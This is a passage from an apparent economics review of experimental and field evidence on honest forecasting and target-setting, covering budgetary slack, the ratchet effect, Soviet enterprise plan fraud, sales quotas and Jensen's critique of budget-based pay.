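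Individual students also varied widely around the averages. In every condition and every round, some built as much slack as possible and others as little as possible. In the private condition, more students chose the maximum as the rounds went on, which suggests that a single round would overstate how honest people remain with practice. Students who called low budgets unethical built less slack, with a correlation of −0.52. This may overstate the influence of ethics, because students answered after choosing their budgets and may have wanted to justify their choices. Scores on a personality test of responsibility, taken the day before, had a correlation of only −0.18 with slack.

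Larger rewards for lying can reduce this honesty. In another experiment, reported in *Honesty Is the Best Policy–When There Is Money in It*, participants were less truthful when more of their pay depended on what they reported. Honest peers made them more truthful, but had less effect when the incentive was strong. The effectiveness of the audit made no significant difference, which is discouraging for schemes that rely on audits to keep reporters honest.

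The pay scheme may also affect whether people see slack as a moral matter. In *Determinants of Moral Judgments Regarding Budgetary Slack*, Hobson, Mellon and Stevens asked participants for their views at the end of a budgeting experiment. Participants who had built a lot of slack under slack-inducing pay judged significant slack unethical on average, while those under truth-inducing pay did not. This may be because people notice a duty to be honest mainly when they lose something by being honest. If so, a principal who introduces truth-inducing pay might lose some of the honesty that people would have offered without it.

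### Honest forecasts and dishonest results

The experiment in *Honest Lies* is closer to the problem of a forecaster who controls the outcome. Participants predicted die rolls and were paid by a scoring rule, but they also reported the results themselves. A participant who cared only about money could have predicted one number with certainty and then claimed to have rolled it, much like the project lead who blocks the June release.

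Participants misreported their rolls but hardly biased their predictions to profit from doing so. Although 95% were willing to give up some money to look honest, only 44% showed a preference for honesty itself. Once they had made themselves look honest, they cheated as much as they could.

The scoring rule therefore distorted forecasts less than theory would suggest, but sensible-looking forecasts were poor evidence that the same people would report results truthfully. A principal who can observe the outcome directly would prevent such misreporting. The risk remains where the forecaster also supplies the test results used to judge its forecast.

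### Holding back output

Chow, Cooper and Haddad tested a simple ratchet in 1991 by setting a minimum budget based on each worker's past output. According to Stevens, this reduced slack as effectively as truth-inducing pay. But the experiment lasted no more than three rounds, so workers had little to gain from keeping later minimums low. The slack measure might also have missed workers who held back output from the start, because their low output would have given them low minimums. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the theory that a ratchet encourages workers to hide what they can do.

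Later experimenters looked for hidden output directly. Charness and colleagues describe a two-period game that Chaudhuri ran in 1998, in which agents knew their own type and principals did not. Most agents revealed their type in the first period, even when a principal who knew it would have used it against them, and principals often failed to take advantage of the information. The game was fairly complex, and the instructions did not describe a familiar setting that might have helped participants see the danger of revealing their type.

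Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming against managers in incentive systems*, ran an experiment in China with students and with managers who had dealt with planners in real life. One player acted as the head of a firm and chose its output, and another acted as a planner and set the firm's later terms in response. The stakes were high relative to participants' incomes. Players learned only gradually to hide a firm's strength by choosing low output, and many never did so consistently. Multiplying the stakes by five made players more strategic at the beginning. Describing the game in terms of planners and managers made the managers more strategic but had little effect on the students. Experiments with small stakes and abstract instructions may therefore understate how much experienced managers hold back.

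Charness and colleagues simplified the game further. Their participants, 159 students in France, played either firms that rented out a campus food stall or skilled workers who ran one. A computer played the unskilled workers, who made up two thirds of the workforce. In the first stage, a skilled worker earned 35 points from high output and 22.5 from low output. The firm saw the output and chose a low or a high rent for the second stage, in which payoffs counted double. A skilled worker who produced high output in both stages earned 69 points if the firm charged the high rent. One who produced low output first and high output second earned 92.5 points if the firm was fooled into charging the low rent.

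Without competition, skilled workers chose high output 93% of the time when the game had only one stage, but only 38% of the time when they had earnings in a second stage to protect. Charness and colleagues then added competition by matching each worker with two firms, or each firm with two workers.

| Version of the game | Skilled workers choosing high output in the first stage | Firms charging the high rent after high output | Firms charging the high rent after low output |
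|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, one worker | 38% | 92% | 12% |
| Two firms for each worker | 100% | 30% | 5% |
| Two workers for each firm | 88% | 94% | 46% |

Competition worked for different reasons in the two cases. When two firms wanted each worker, a firm that charged the high rent usually lost the worker to its rival. When two workers wanted each job, firms offered the second-stage job to the other worker 37% of the time after low output but 9% of the time after high output. Concealment was less valuable because a worker who produced little might lose the job and never benefit from the low rent.

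Without competition, the predicted equilibrium was for every skilled worker to hide their skill. Of the 14 people in this role, nine rarely revealed it, four always did and one chose almost at random. Given how firms responded, revealing it cost about 16 points (16 euro cents) a round, or €3.30 over the 20 rounds, so workers lost little by doing so. The results are stronger evidence for the direction of the ratchet effect than for its size.

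The relationships in these games are also very short. Charness and colleagues paired participants with new partners in each round, so a reputation could last for only two stages. A company that deals with the same regulator for twenty years has much more to protect, but also more time to build trust. Field data cover longer relationships, but hidden output is harder to detect in them. *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (2016) notes that workers who restrict their output are difficult to identify, despite many anecdotes about them.

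### Forecasts passed from sales to operations

In many companies, the sales department forecasts demand and the operations department decides how much to order. Sales staff who earn a bonus on every unit sold have a reason to exaggerate their forecasts, because they want operations to order plenty. Scheele (2017), in *Designing Incentive Systems for Truthful Forecast Information Sharing Within a Firm*, reports joint research with Ulrich Thonemann and Marco Slikker on whether penalties for forecast errors can correct this.

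Half of the 64 students in the main experiment played sales and half played operations. In each round, the sales player privately learned the expected demand, which averaged 100 units, and sent a forecast to the operations player. The operations player then chose an order and lost 10 points for each unit it was above or below actual demand. Actual demand varied randomly around expected demand, with a standard deviation of 30 units. Each student played eight rounds under each of four schemes. All four gave the sales player a bonus for each unit sold, and most also penalized forecasts that were too high or too low.

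| Bonus per unit sold | Penalty per unit forecast too high | Penalty per unit forecast too low | Predicted exaggeration | Actual average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0 | none stable | 40.7 |
| 14 | 3 | 3 | none stable | 13.3 |
| 12 | 7 | 7 | 44.0 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20.2 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 38.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 15.7 | −8.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −16.7 |
| 10 | 12 | 2 | 0 | −14.8 |

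With no penalty, sales players' forecasts were about 41 units too high on average but still rose and fell with true expected demand, with a correlation of 0.56. The predictions assume that both players care only about their own earnings, in which case sales players would have no reason to tell the truth and operations players would have to ignore them. Operations players instead reduced the forecasts by about 39 units on average, which nearly corrected the bias. But because some sales players exaggerated much more than others, orders were still less accurate than under any other scheme.

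When sales players faced a penalty, they exaggerated much less than predicted. The scheme with penalties of 10 and 0 shows why a principal can overcorrect. Suppose a sales player raises an honest forecast by one unit, and operations trusts it and orders one more unit. The extra unit has a 50% chance of being sold, so at a bonus of 10 it earns the player 5 points on average. It also has a 50% chance of adding 10 points to the penalty, which loses the player 5 points on average. The expected gain and loss are equal, so a purely selfish player would be honest, but the students forecast almost 17 units too low.

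Scheele explains this with a model in which people dislike lying and also dislike penalties more than they like equal bonuses. The best-fitting version implies that students felt a penalty about 3.6 times as strongly as an equal bonus on average, and that each unit of distortion felt like a loss of 1.8 points. How much each motive contributes is uncertain, because both lower forecasts in most of the schemes. But the model with both motives fits the data significantly better than a model with either one alone.

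On these estimates, reluctance to lie would keep forecasts honest without any penalties only if the sales bonus were about 3.6 points or less. Above that, the company still needs a penalty, but a smaller one. At a bonus of 10, the penalty for forecasting too high has to exceed the penalty for forecasting too low by only about 2 to 4 points, compared with 10 if players were selfish. Scheele used a gap of 2 in a second experiment with 32 new students, and their forecasts were close to the truth. A company could not simply copy these numbers, because 10 points were worth one euro cent and people may not value honesty in the same proportion when thousands of euros depend on the forecast.

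### The pilot at a drug company

Scheele's team also followed a pilot at a large European pharmaceutical company, where product managers forecast monthly sales three months ahead. The company had rewarded the managers for revenue and market share but not for accuracy, and they tended to forecast too high to ensure they had enough stock. In January 2010 the company's sales unit in one country added an accuracy target, which determined 6% of a product manager's bonus, or less than 1% of annual salary.

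| | Year before the announcement | Six months of planning | First year of the new pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts above actual sales, prescription medicines | 58.0% | 48.6% | 52.6% |
| Forecasts above actual sales, consumer products | 68.6% | 61.1% | 55.4% |
| Average accuracy, prescription medicines | 71.0% | 71.2% | 72.2% |
| Average accuracy, consumer products | 55.2% | 59.4% | 62.6% |

Unlike the students, these managers could influence sales, for example by running a marketing campaign. A reward for accuracy might have tempted them to cancel a campaign that would take sales above the forecast. But revenue and market share determined 38% of the bonus, more than six times the weight of accuracy, so holding back sales would rarely have increased their bonus. In that respect the design resembles the scoring rules that add a reward for a good outcome to a reward for accuracy.

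The pilot had no comparison group, so other changes in the market may explain some of the improvement. Much of the fall in over-forecasting came in the second half of 2009, after the company had announced the project but before the new pay began. Scheele warns that seasonal effects may distort the figures for those six months, but if the early fall was real, extra pay cannot have been its only cause. The head of product management for prescription medicines thought the crucial change was that managers now had to discuss their accuracy with their boss, and said that "nobody likes to present an objective that he did not meet".

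## Field evidence: Soviet enterprises

Soviet factory directors had much more at stake than the laboratory participants, who could gain a few euros by hiding their output. Harrison (2010), in *Forging Success*, cites the economist Joseph Berliner's finding from the 1950s that missing the monthly plan by one percentage point cost a director a bonus worth 20 to 50% of basic salary, and in individual cases up to 200%. Directors therefore cared strongly about how planners set the plan.

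### Targets based on last year's output

Planners based an enterprise's annual target on its output the year before. Granick argues in *Economic Innovation and Economic Management* (1978) that from about 1940 this ratchet led directors with easy plans to relax once they were sure of meeting them. Directors with hard plans had no spare output to hold back.

In the 1930s, directors changed jobs too often to worry much about next year's target. In several branches of heavy industry in 1934 and 1936, a quarter to a third of them had held their posts for less than a year. By 1962, most directors of Leningrad's leading enterprises had apparently held their posts for more than fifteen years. This fits the theory that frequent transfers weaken the ratchet effect, but Granick infers the change in behaviour rather than measuring it.

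The ratchet is hard to find in the statistics. If good results led to much harder targets, a ministry that did well against its plan one year should tend to do worse the next. Granick found the opposite in data from the early 1950s. However, the Soviet complaints concerned individual enterprises, for which he had no data, and a ministry could raise a strong factory's target and ease a weak one's without changing its own total. Ministries did ease some targets. In an article in JPRS's *Translations on USSR Economic Affairs* (1977), a US government collection of translated Soviet documents, the premier of Kirgizia complained that ministries had cut the 1976 sales plans of struggling plants instead of helping them.

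A similar ratchet affected materials. Kushnirsky (1982), who spent almost 14 years at a research institute of Gosplan, the state planning committee, reports in *Soviet Planning* that when Gosplan approved allowances of materials per unit of output, it required a reduction from the previous year's actual use. Enterprises responded by keeping their stated needs high enough to absorb the cut.

### Hidden capacity

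Directors also kept secret stocks of equipment, materials and labour, which planners would have put to use if they had known about them. Harrison found archival cases of a textile factory near Vladimir that met its 1952 plan with machines it was not supposed to have, and a cotton farm in Uzbekistan that overstated its yields by leaving some of its land out of the accounts.

These reserves were partly insurance against supplies not arriving and planners suddenly raising the target. A director who asked for a low target might have wanted an easy bonus or feared a shortage of supplies. Output figures alone aren't enough to distinguish the two motives.

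An experiment at the Shchekino chemical plant is clearer evidence of hidden labour. From 1967 the plant could cut staff without losing any of its wage fund, so the remaining workers could share the savings. According to Kushnirsky, it laid off 853 people in under two years, by his rough estimate a tenth of the workforce. Its managers had presumably known for some time that the plant could manage with fewer workers, but had little reason to admit it while the savings went elsewhere.

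The authorities could make only limited use of what they learned. They had required other enterprises to hire the dismissed workers, which could work for a few plants but not for the whole economy. They extended the experiment to several other enterprises and ended it in the early 1970s. The result from one plant also can't show how much labour a typical enterprise was hiding.

### False reports

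Some directors falsely reported meeting their targets. Harrison studied the records of two official efforts to catch them. A secret decree of July 1946 led to 160 trials by the following June, and 59 of them left usable summaries. The Communist Party's control commission investigated 101 complaints about frauds committed between 1943 and 1962, and upheld 88. The fraud covered an average of 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the Party cases, counting only cases whose records give the share.

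One common method was to borrow output from the next month. On 31 August 1943, a tank factory in Cheliabinsk reported that it had met its August plan, which it did not complete until 15 September. On 2 October it reported completing 100.3% of its September plan, but it did not reach that quota until 15 October. The regional Party leaders knew about the September shortfall and told the director to make it up quietly.

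Other schemes needed a buyer's help. In 1960, officials in the Ovruch district of Ukraine gave farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes that the farms had not delivered. The state paid the farms 340 roubles a ton, and the farms agreed to pay back 700 roubles a ton if they failed to deliver by spring. They did not deliver and had to pay 1.4 million roubles. Both the farms and the procurement office had met their plans on paper, but the farms had lost 720,000 roubles and the potatoes never reached the industrial towns that needed them.

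Every payment formula described earlier assumes that the principal can check the result. But Soviet planners often relied for this on people who shared the enterprise's interest in a good figure. Local Party officials also had to report success to their own superiors, so they had a reason to help hide failure.

Managers who lied rarely claimed to have far exceeded the plan. In the 16 Party cases that record the claimed result, the lowest claim was 100% of the plan and the median was 100.9%. Harrison attributes this to the ratchet, noting that managers were passing up generous rewards for exceeding the plan. But the pattern might have arisen without it, because a manager who mainly wanted the bonus for meeting the plan had little reason to risk a bigger lie.

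Punishment was usually light, though it was harsh in the 1946–47 campaign, when courts passed four death sentences. Four in five of the Party cases ended in a transfer to another post or something milder, and Harrison found no link between the size of a fraud and the penalty.

Officials could also gain by promising too much. In 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev began a campaign to match American meat consumption by 1965, which required deliveries to rise from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the Party chief of Riazan province, made ambitious promises that Khrushchev publicly endorsed. Farms in the province slaughtered huge numbers of livestock. Officials counted some meat more than once and included deliveries that had not yet happened. Larionov shot himself when the scandal broke in January 1961.

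### How far to trust the sources

Emigrants told Western researchers that false reporting was widespread but usually small. The frauds recorded in the archives are much larger, but both accounts may be right, because investigators had little reason to open a file on a 1% exaggeration. Harrison estimates, using assumed figures, that they recorded only about one minor fraud in a thousand.

Each kind of source has its own bias. The emigrants were mostly junior staff who often knew of events second-hand. Censors chose which scandals the newspapers could report. The archives avoid both problems but contain only frauds that someone exposed, and nobody knows how the Party commission selected its cases. The sources therefore show how managers deceived planners, but not what share of managers did so.

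Historians also cannot assume that the distortion was constant. Harrison's Party cases came in three waves, peaking during the war, in 1952 and in 1960, and the frauds tended to be larger in years when there were more of them. This pattern conflicts with the "law of equal cheating" that the economist Alec Nove proposed in 1956, by which managers exaggerate about as much in one year as in another, so that growth rates remain accurate. A planner who applied a fixed discount to every report would have been misled in the peak years.

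### The 1965 reform

By the 1960s, Soviet leaders openly acknowledged that targets based on gross output encouraged the wrong behaviour. In *On Improving Industrial Management*, Premier Kosygin (1965) called for judging enterprises more by sales, profitability and quality, and for giving managers more freedom. Granick reports that bonuses rose from 8.9% of managers' and professionals' earnings in 1964, before the reform, to about 27.5% in 1973.

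The rules for earning bonuses did not stay uniform for long. Each enterprise's bonus fund was supposed to depend on its profitability and on the growth of its sales or profit. But in the garment industry, the best enterprises were about four times as profitable as the worst, largely because of the fabrics and prices they were given, so officials changed the formula to reduce the differences. For coal, they calculated special prices solely to guarantee a minimum bonus fund. Kushnirsky adds that the bonus rates for meeting the same target varied substantially over time, and that managers could use some 30 special bonus funds to make up for penalties.

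This levelling was understandable, since an enterprise could not help having poor fabric or an exhausted mine, but it weakened the link between a director's choices and the bonus.

In the late 1960s, Gosplan began researching how demanding an enterprise's target should be. Kushnirsky considers this an admission that bonuses had failed to make enterprises choose high targets themselves. After more than ten years, the researchers recommended comparing measures such as labour productivity and capacity use with a norm. But to set the norm, planners needed to know what each enterprise could achieve, which was the original difficulty.

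### Counterplans

Under the 1971 reform, which Weitzman modelled, an enterprise in practice chose a higher target by submitting a *counterplan*, a proposal to exceed the five-year plan's figure for that year. From 1973, according to Kushnirsky, the bonus fund rose or fell with the gap between the annual target and that figure.

As early as 1976, Weitzman noted that some enterprises seemed to have difficulty understanding or applying the scheme, and that planners were sometimes unsure how strictly to apply the bonus formula after unexpected events. He also noted that officials had adjusted earlier schemes to even out bonus funds, and warned that doing so systematically would defeat the schemes' purpose.

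The number of enterprises drawing up counterplans fell from 16,900 in 1975 to 13,700 in 1976. In an interview translated by JPRS, the trade union official I. M. Vladychenko blamed weak incentives and ministries that were slow to review proposals. He also said that enterprises had often drawn up counterplans without settling where the extra materials would come from or who would buy the extra goods. Vladychenko was promoting new rules and had a reason to criticise the old ones, but such a large fall was awkward for an official to admit. The new five-year plan that began in 1976 may also have contributed, since its targets may have been harder to exceed.

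The new rules, approved in January 1977, doubled the ordinary bonus rate for output promised in a counterplan. Output above the counterplan earned a bonus at least 30% below the ordinary rate. For 1978 to 1980, an enterprise that missed its counterplan but met the five-year figure would lose money from its fund at the doubled rate.

Suppose the five-year figure is 80 units, the ordinary rate is 5 roubles a unit, and the enterprise will produce 100.

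| Counterplan | Added for the higher target | Adjustment for producing 100 | Total added to the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | +35 | 135 |
| 100 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 120 | 400 | −200 | 200 |

The enterprise loses by promising too little, but its fund is no smaller if it promises too much. In Weitzman's terms, the earlier standards required γ to be higher than β, but the two were now equal. The fund therefore did not deter inflated promises. Ministries could still reject or correct a proposal, and staff would receive smaller personal bonuses after a shortfall, but the rules let their superiors decide how much smaller.

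The rules for 1977 also let superiors approve the doubled rate for an enterprise that missed its counterplan for reasons beyond its control. This protected enterprises whose supplies arrived late, but it also meant that a director's bonus might depend on persuading a ministry afterwards that the shortfall was someone else's fault.

From 1978, a counterplan that the ministry accepted became part of the annual plan. The rules did not require planners to disregard it when setting later targets, so the ratchet could still operate. The five-year figures were supposed to prevent this, but Granick found no serious evidence that such figures existed for individual enterprises. Even for ministries, the figures had no independent effect on annual sales targets between 1971 and 1975.

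### Whether anyone tested the scheme

These departures from the rules suggest that the Soviet Union never properly tried the scheme that Weitzman described. Kontorovich and Shlapentokh (1986), in *Organizational Innovation*, argue more generally that there is little point in analysing the content of a Soviet reform that officials never implemented. If enterprises had no stable starting point and could not rely on the announced rates, their low targets are weak evidence of how they would have responded to the formula itself.

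Kushnirsky accepts that officials were reluctant to carry out the 1965 reform in full, but thinks it would have disappointed anyway. Managers controlled large resources and earned bonuses for success, but did not pay for failure out of their own pockets. Rewards for high targets therefore led them to demand more materials and equipment.

Shortages make the two explanations hard to separate. According to Kushnirsky, enterprises did not learn what supplies they would actually receive until after the year had begun, and then had to change their production plans. Even an honest director would often have made a poor forecast under those conditions. A fair test would have compared similar enterprises with equally reliable supplies under different bonus rules, but none of these studies had such data.

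The evidence therefore shows little about whether Weitzman's formula produces honest targets, but more about whether planners can keep to its terms. Planners had clear reasons to help unlucky enterprises, reduce unequal bonuses and use new information, and each of these made the announced rates less reliable. In 1979 the government changed the bonus rules again, making labour productivity, quality and completed deliveries the main criteria. Hewett (1984) describes new reforms every five or six years, roughly in time with the next five-year plan. A director who revealed spare capacity under one set of rules could expect planners to know about it when the next set took effect.

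## Field evidence: sales quotas and company budgets

Companies set targets for their staff much as Soviet planners did, and a few have let researchers study detailed records of the results. A sales manager needs to know how much each salesperson will sell, both to plan production and to judge the salesperson fairly. Someone who sells $1 million of equipment in a declining region may have worked harder than someone who sells $2 million in a booming one. Managers usually set a *quota*, a sales target for each territory or person. *Bonuses Versus Commissions* (2013) reports that 95% of Fortune 500 companies in one survey used pay plans with a quota.

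The salesperson knows the most about the territory. Chen notes that if the manager simply asks for a forecast and turns it into a quota, the salesperson will submit the lowest figure possible. Salespeople can also often choose when to close a deal, which lets them move sales from one quarter to another, much as Soviet directors borrowed output from the next month.

### Gonik's scheme at IBM Brazil

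Gonik described his bonus scheme for IBM's Brazilian sales staff in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1978. He wanted to pay people for the amount they sold, to reward effort even in difficult territories, and to get fresh market information for planning. The bonus depends on the company's objective for the territory, the salesperson's own forecast, and actual sales. The formula is the same as in the three-rate Soviet scheme, with the forecast and sales measured as percentages of the objective.

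Suppose a salesperson earns $120 for each percentage point they forecast and sell, earns $60 for each point they sell above the forecast, and loses $180 for each point they fall short.

| Actual sales, as a share of the objective | Forecast of 50% | Forecast of 100% | Forecast of 150% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $6,000 | $3,000 | $0 |
| 100% | $9,000 | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| 150% | $12,000 | $15,000 | $18,000 |

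In each row, the bonus is highest when the forecast matches actual sales. In each column, it rises with sales, so someone who forecast too low still gains by selling more.

The salesperson earns more if the company sets a low objective, as with the tentative target in the Soviet scheme. The company therefore can't base the objective on the salesperson's forecast and needs another source, such as sales in similar territories.

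Selling more always raises a salesperson's pay within one period, but delaying a sale can raise their total pay across periods. Suppose a salesperson forecasts 100% of the objective for each of two quarters, but customers are ready to buy 110% in the first and 90% in the second. Closing every deal on time earns the salesperson $12,600 and then $10,200, or $22,800 in total. Delaying sales worth 10% of the objective until the second quarter earns $12,000 in each quarter, which is $1,200 more in total, and makes both forecasts match actual sales exactly. Even if the salesperson could lower the second forecast to 90% in time, delaying the deals would earn $600 more than closing them on time.

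The evidence that the scheme worked at IBM is weak. Chen writes only that it was successful "according to Gonik", who designed it, and gives no figures on forecasts or sales before and after it was introduced.

### What the forecast is worth

Chen instead used a model to estimate the scheme's value. In the model, a company must decide how much to produce before it knows demand. If it produces too much, it sells the surplus at a loss, and if it produces too little, it pays for an emergency production run. The salesperson knows whether the market is good or poor, and the company can learn this from the forecast. A cautious salesperson may bias the forecast, but by the same amount in both markets, so a company that knows how cautious the salesperson is can correct for it.

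In Chen's 81 numerical examples, a company that offered everyone the same straight-line contract, and so learned nothing about the market before production, earned on average 3.97% less than one that used Gonik's scheme. A company that offered the best menu of two straight-line contracts did better than with Gonik's scheme, but still earned 8.82% less than it could have if it could observe both the market and the salesperson's effort.

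The menu's advantage over Gonik's scheme was larger when good and poor markets differed more, because the menu gives the salesperson a stronger incentive in the good market. Chen also tried a curved version of Gonik's scheme that does the same, but preliminary calculations suggested that it reduced the menu's advantage only slightly.

Chen points out that changing the assumed operating costs can make these percentages as large or small as one likes, so they are not estimates for real companies. The model also covers only one salesperson and one period, so it leaves out rising quotas and delayed deals. *Compensation Schemes for Salespersons Who Forecast Demand* notes that Chen does not show that his menu is the best possible pay scheme.

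### Moving deals between quarters

The best field evidence on deal timing comes from the business software industry. *The Cost of Comp Plans* (Kwak, 2014) describes the industry's usual pay plan, in which the commission rate rises with a salesperson's total sales for the quarter or year. A salesperson therefore earns more by closing four deals in one quarter than by closing one in each of four quarters.

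Suppose the commission rate is 5% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 15% on anything above that. A salesperson has four deals worth $500,000 each, two due this quarter and two due next quarter. Closing them on schedule earns $100,000 in commission. If the salesperson instead offers next quarter's two customers an extra 10% off to sign this quarter, the commission rises to $185,000. The company loses $100,000 in revenue and pays $85,000 more in commission for the same four sales. A planner who looked only at the quarterly totals would think demand had surged and then collapsed.

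Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a leading software vendor with this kind of plan. According to Kwak, the data covered nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years. For each deal, Larkin calculated how closing a quarter earlier or later would have changed the salesperson's pay, then estimated the extra discount they gave to close in the quarter that paid them more. He found that salespeople accepted significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial reason to close, which cost the vendor 6–8% of its revenue. With about 1,100 deals a year averaging $350,000, that is roughly $23–31 million a year.

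A reader who commented on Kwak's article, and reported 25 years in the industry, blamed managers instead. The reader said that salespeople could rarely give a 30% discount without approval, and that executives push everyone to close deals before the quarter ends. This may explain part of the pattern, but general end-of-quarter pressure alone would not explain why discounts depended on each salesperson's own commission. Managers may have approved discounts that salespeople had personal reasons to request.

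The 6–8% also leaves out the plan's possible benefits. Kwak notes that rising commission rates may make salespeople work harder, and the extra sales might be worth more than the lost revenue. Larkin suggests that such plans may particularly attract overconfident salespeople, who work hard for high rates they are unlikely to reach.

Similar patterns appear in other industries. According to Steenburgh, Oyer found in 1998 that companies' reported revenue tends to rise in the last quarter of their fiscal year and dip in the first. Staff might be moving deals into the old year, or working harder as the deadline approaches and resting afterwards. Both would have the same effect on a company's total revenue. Chicago Booth's *Why Your Sales Force Needs Smarter Incentives* reports that sales efforts at the contact-lens maker CooperVision often rose and fell with each sales cycle, which fits the second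 explanation. Larkin's price data are better evidence of moved deals, since someone who was only working harder would have less need to offer bigger discounts.

The difference matters for forecasting. If staff worked harder in December, the company gained sales, and January's dip is little evidence about demand. If they moved deals from January into December, a manager who used December as a guide would order too much stock.

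### Quotas that rise after a good year

The ratchet effect can weaken Gonik's scheme too. Suppose the company in the earlier example sets each year's objective equal to the previous year's sales. If a salesperson who has been selling 100 units a year starts forecasting and selling 120, they earn $14,400 instead of $12,000 in the first year, but only $12,000 in every later year.

Few field studies measure how much people hold back in response, but the estimate from the Chilean drinks company described earlier suggests that the effect can be large. *How to Really Motivate Salespeople* warns only that raising quotas after a good year "may hurt long-term results".

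Holding back is harder to detect than discounting, because a company's records show the low price of a rushed deal but not a deal that nobody pursued. Interviews can provide some of the missing evidence. *How Salespeople Game the System* (Gardner, Wong and Butler, 2025) draws on interviews in several industries to identify eight common kinds of abuse, including sandbagging (usually understating prospects or saving deals for later), falsifying data and inventing customers. Interviews show that people do these things, but they don't measure how much business companies lose as a result.

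Some companies try to get better forecasts by letting sales staff help set their own targets. Selling Power's *The Force Is with You* (2010) reports that a Sony division did this after its goals damaged morale. Bill Holbird, the division's sales manager, said a quota-setter who disliked a salesperson could double that person's goal. He believed the staff could forecast much more accurately because they knew the field.

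Sony changed the pay plan at the same time. The old plan paid nothing until a salesperson reached 90% of the goal, so staff had a strong reason to want a low goal. The new plan paid from the first dollar of sales. Any improvement in forecasts might have come from the new payment terms, the invitation to take part, or both. The article also reports only the opinion of the manager in charge and does not compare forecasts with sales.

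### Budgets that come true

Managers who don't sell anything themselves can also move results between periods. Jensen describes a common plan that pays no bonus below 80% of the budgeted result, a bonus that rises with performance from 80% to 120%, and nothing more above that. A manager who is just short of 80% gains by bringing revenue forward and postponing expenses. A manager who has no hope of reaching 80% gains by doing the opposite, since there is no bonus left to lose this year and next year's becomes easier to earn. A manager near the cap also gains by saving any surplus for next year.

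Jensen saw a durable-goods manufacturer do the first two in one autumn. In September its managers, who were struggling to earn their bonuses, announced a 10% price rise from 2 January, which gave customers a reason to order before the end of the year. In November, when it was clear they would miss the bonus anyway, they announced the largest quarterly loss in the company's history. Jensen can't prove why they did either, but the timing of both fits their bonus incentives.

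According to Kroger, some executives at Ralphs, a supermarket chain it owns, hid good results. When a quarter's results exceeded the budget, they put the surplus into other accounts instead of reporting it as income. The budget would have looked accurate to a planner at Kroger, even though Ralphs had done better than expected.

The pressure to meet a forecast can start outside the company. IBM's *How to break free from the short-term performance trap* describes a published earnings forecast as a contract with investors, who punish a company heavily if it falls short. That forecast determines the company's internal budgets. Jensen describes a company whose finance chief started with the profit Wall Street analysts expected and worked backwards to a target. Divisions submitted low forecasts and argued that they could not do better. Top management then divided the shortfall among them, and the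 best negotiators got the easiest targets.

Over five years, the only target the company consistently met was net income, and managers' bonuses depended directly on it. Revenues and expenses were at least 10% above or below plan. When revenue fell short, as it usually did, managers cut spending, mostly on research and investment, until net income matched the forecast.

This company's profit forecasts were very accurate, but the errors in its revenue and spending forecasts show that it achieved this mainly by adjusting one to offset the other, not by predicting its performance well. A principal can check for this by comparing the forecast that determines the reporter's reward with related forecasts that do not. If only the rewarded forecast is accurate, the reporter has probably steered the result to match it.

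The adjustments also did harm that the profit figure did not show. One division knew from the mid-1990s that it had to redesign a product for security reasons. Each year it asked for an easier target because of the cost, top management refused, and the work never started. In 1998 the division lost $30 million to fraud, about half of which the redesign could have prevented.

Sometimes managers adjust only the accounts. James Bingham, a former assistant treasurer of Xerox who sued the company for firing him, told investigators that executives often gave accountants numerical goals for producing profit through "accounting actions". In 2001 Xerox disclosed that one-time transactions and changes in accounting estimates had contributed $845 million of its $2.1 billion in pre-tax profits over three years. It maintained that it had accounted for these items appropriately, though it restated its results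 for other errors.

Jensen chose these cases to illustrate a problem, and several are scandals. They show how managers make forecasts come true, but not how many companies' forecasts are accurate for this reason.

### Jensen's proposal

Jensen wants companies to keep budgets for planning but stop using them to decide pay and promotion. If a manager received 1% of the division's profit, for example, a profit of $1 million would bring $10,000 whether the budget had been $800,000 or $1.2 million, so the manager would gain nothing by arguing for a lower budget. Pay must rise linearly with profit, without hurdles or caps. If the rate rises with performance, as in software sales, managers gain by bunching results into one period. If the rate falls above some point, as it does above the forecast in Gonik's scheme, they gain by spreading results evenly across periods.

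In one of his examples, a regional sales chief at a large beverage company greatly underestimated demand for the quarter to get a target he could easily beat, and insisted that the figure was accurate. The operations staff believed him, and the region ran out of the company's main product during a holiday season. If the sales chief had earned a fixed commission on every case sold, he would have wanted enough stock.

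However, he might then have asked for too much stock, much as the students in Scheele's experiment exaggerated demand when they earned a bonus on every sale and faced no penalty for errors. *Contracting under Delegation and Mismatch* reports that sales forecasts were 16.2% too high on average at a drug company that Scheele and colleagues studied. It also reports that store managers at the clothing chain Zara, whose pay depended on their stores' total sales, often ordered more than they needed, especially when they thought the warehouse might ration supplies.

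Jensen's proposal therefore works best when the forecast doesn't affect what the forecaster receives. If the forecast determines how much stock, staff or money they get, the company needs to reward accuracy or charge for what they request. A fixed commission also gives the salesperson no financial reason to forecast carefully. Chen's 3.97% suggests roughly what a company might lose if its salespeople didn't bother to supply useful forecasts. If they gave honest, careful forecasts without being paid for them, the company could get the same information and keep the simpler contract.

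Straight-line pay also rewards effort poorly when territories differ. Andris Zoltners, a sales consultant, told Selling Power that a territory's potential explains high sales better than the salesperson's performance does. A single commission rate therefore pays some people mostly for having a good territory. In Chen's model, the company must offer enough to keep a salesperson in a poor market, which means overpaying one in a good market. The best commission rate falls as the difference between markets grows. In a third of Chen's examples, the best single contract is a salary with no commission. Companies can set different quotas or salaries to correct for territory, but this again gives salespeople a reason to understate what their territory could produce.

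Jensen cites 2001 work by Schweitzer and colleagues, which found that the satisfaction of reaching a goal is enough to make people manipulate results even when no payment depends on it. He also accepts that under straight-line pay, dishonest managers would still overstate their results and companies would still need good controls.

Jensen believes his reform could raise productivity by 50–100% where the problem exists, but the evidence for this is weak. It comes mainly from Donald Roy, who worked in a machine shop for almost a year and secretly recorded how he and his co-workers held back output under a piece-rate system. In 1952 Roy estimated that ending the practice would raise the shop's productivity by 33–150%. Lathe operators may be able to hold back far more than a sales team or a division can, and Jensen acknowledges he knows of no good estimate for the economy as a whole.

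## Field evidence: energy networks and car makers forecasting to their regulators

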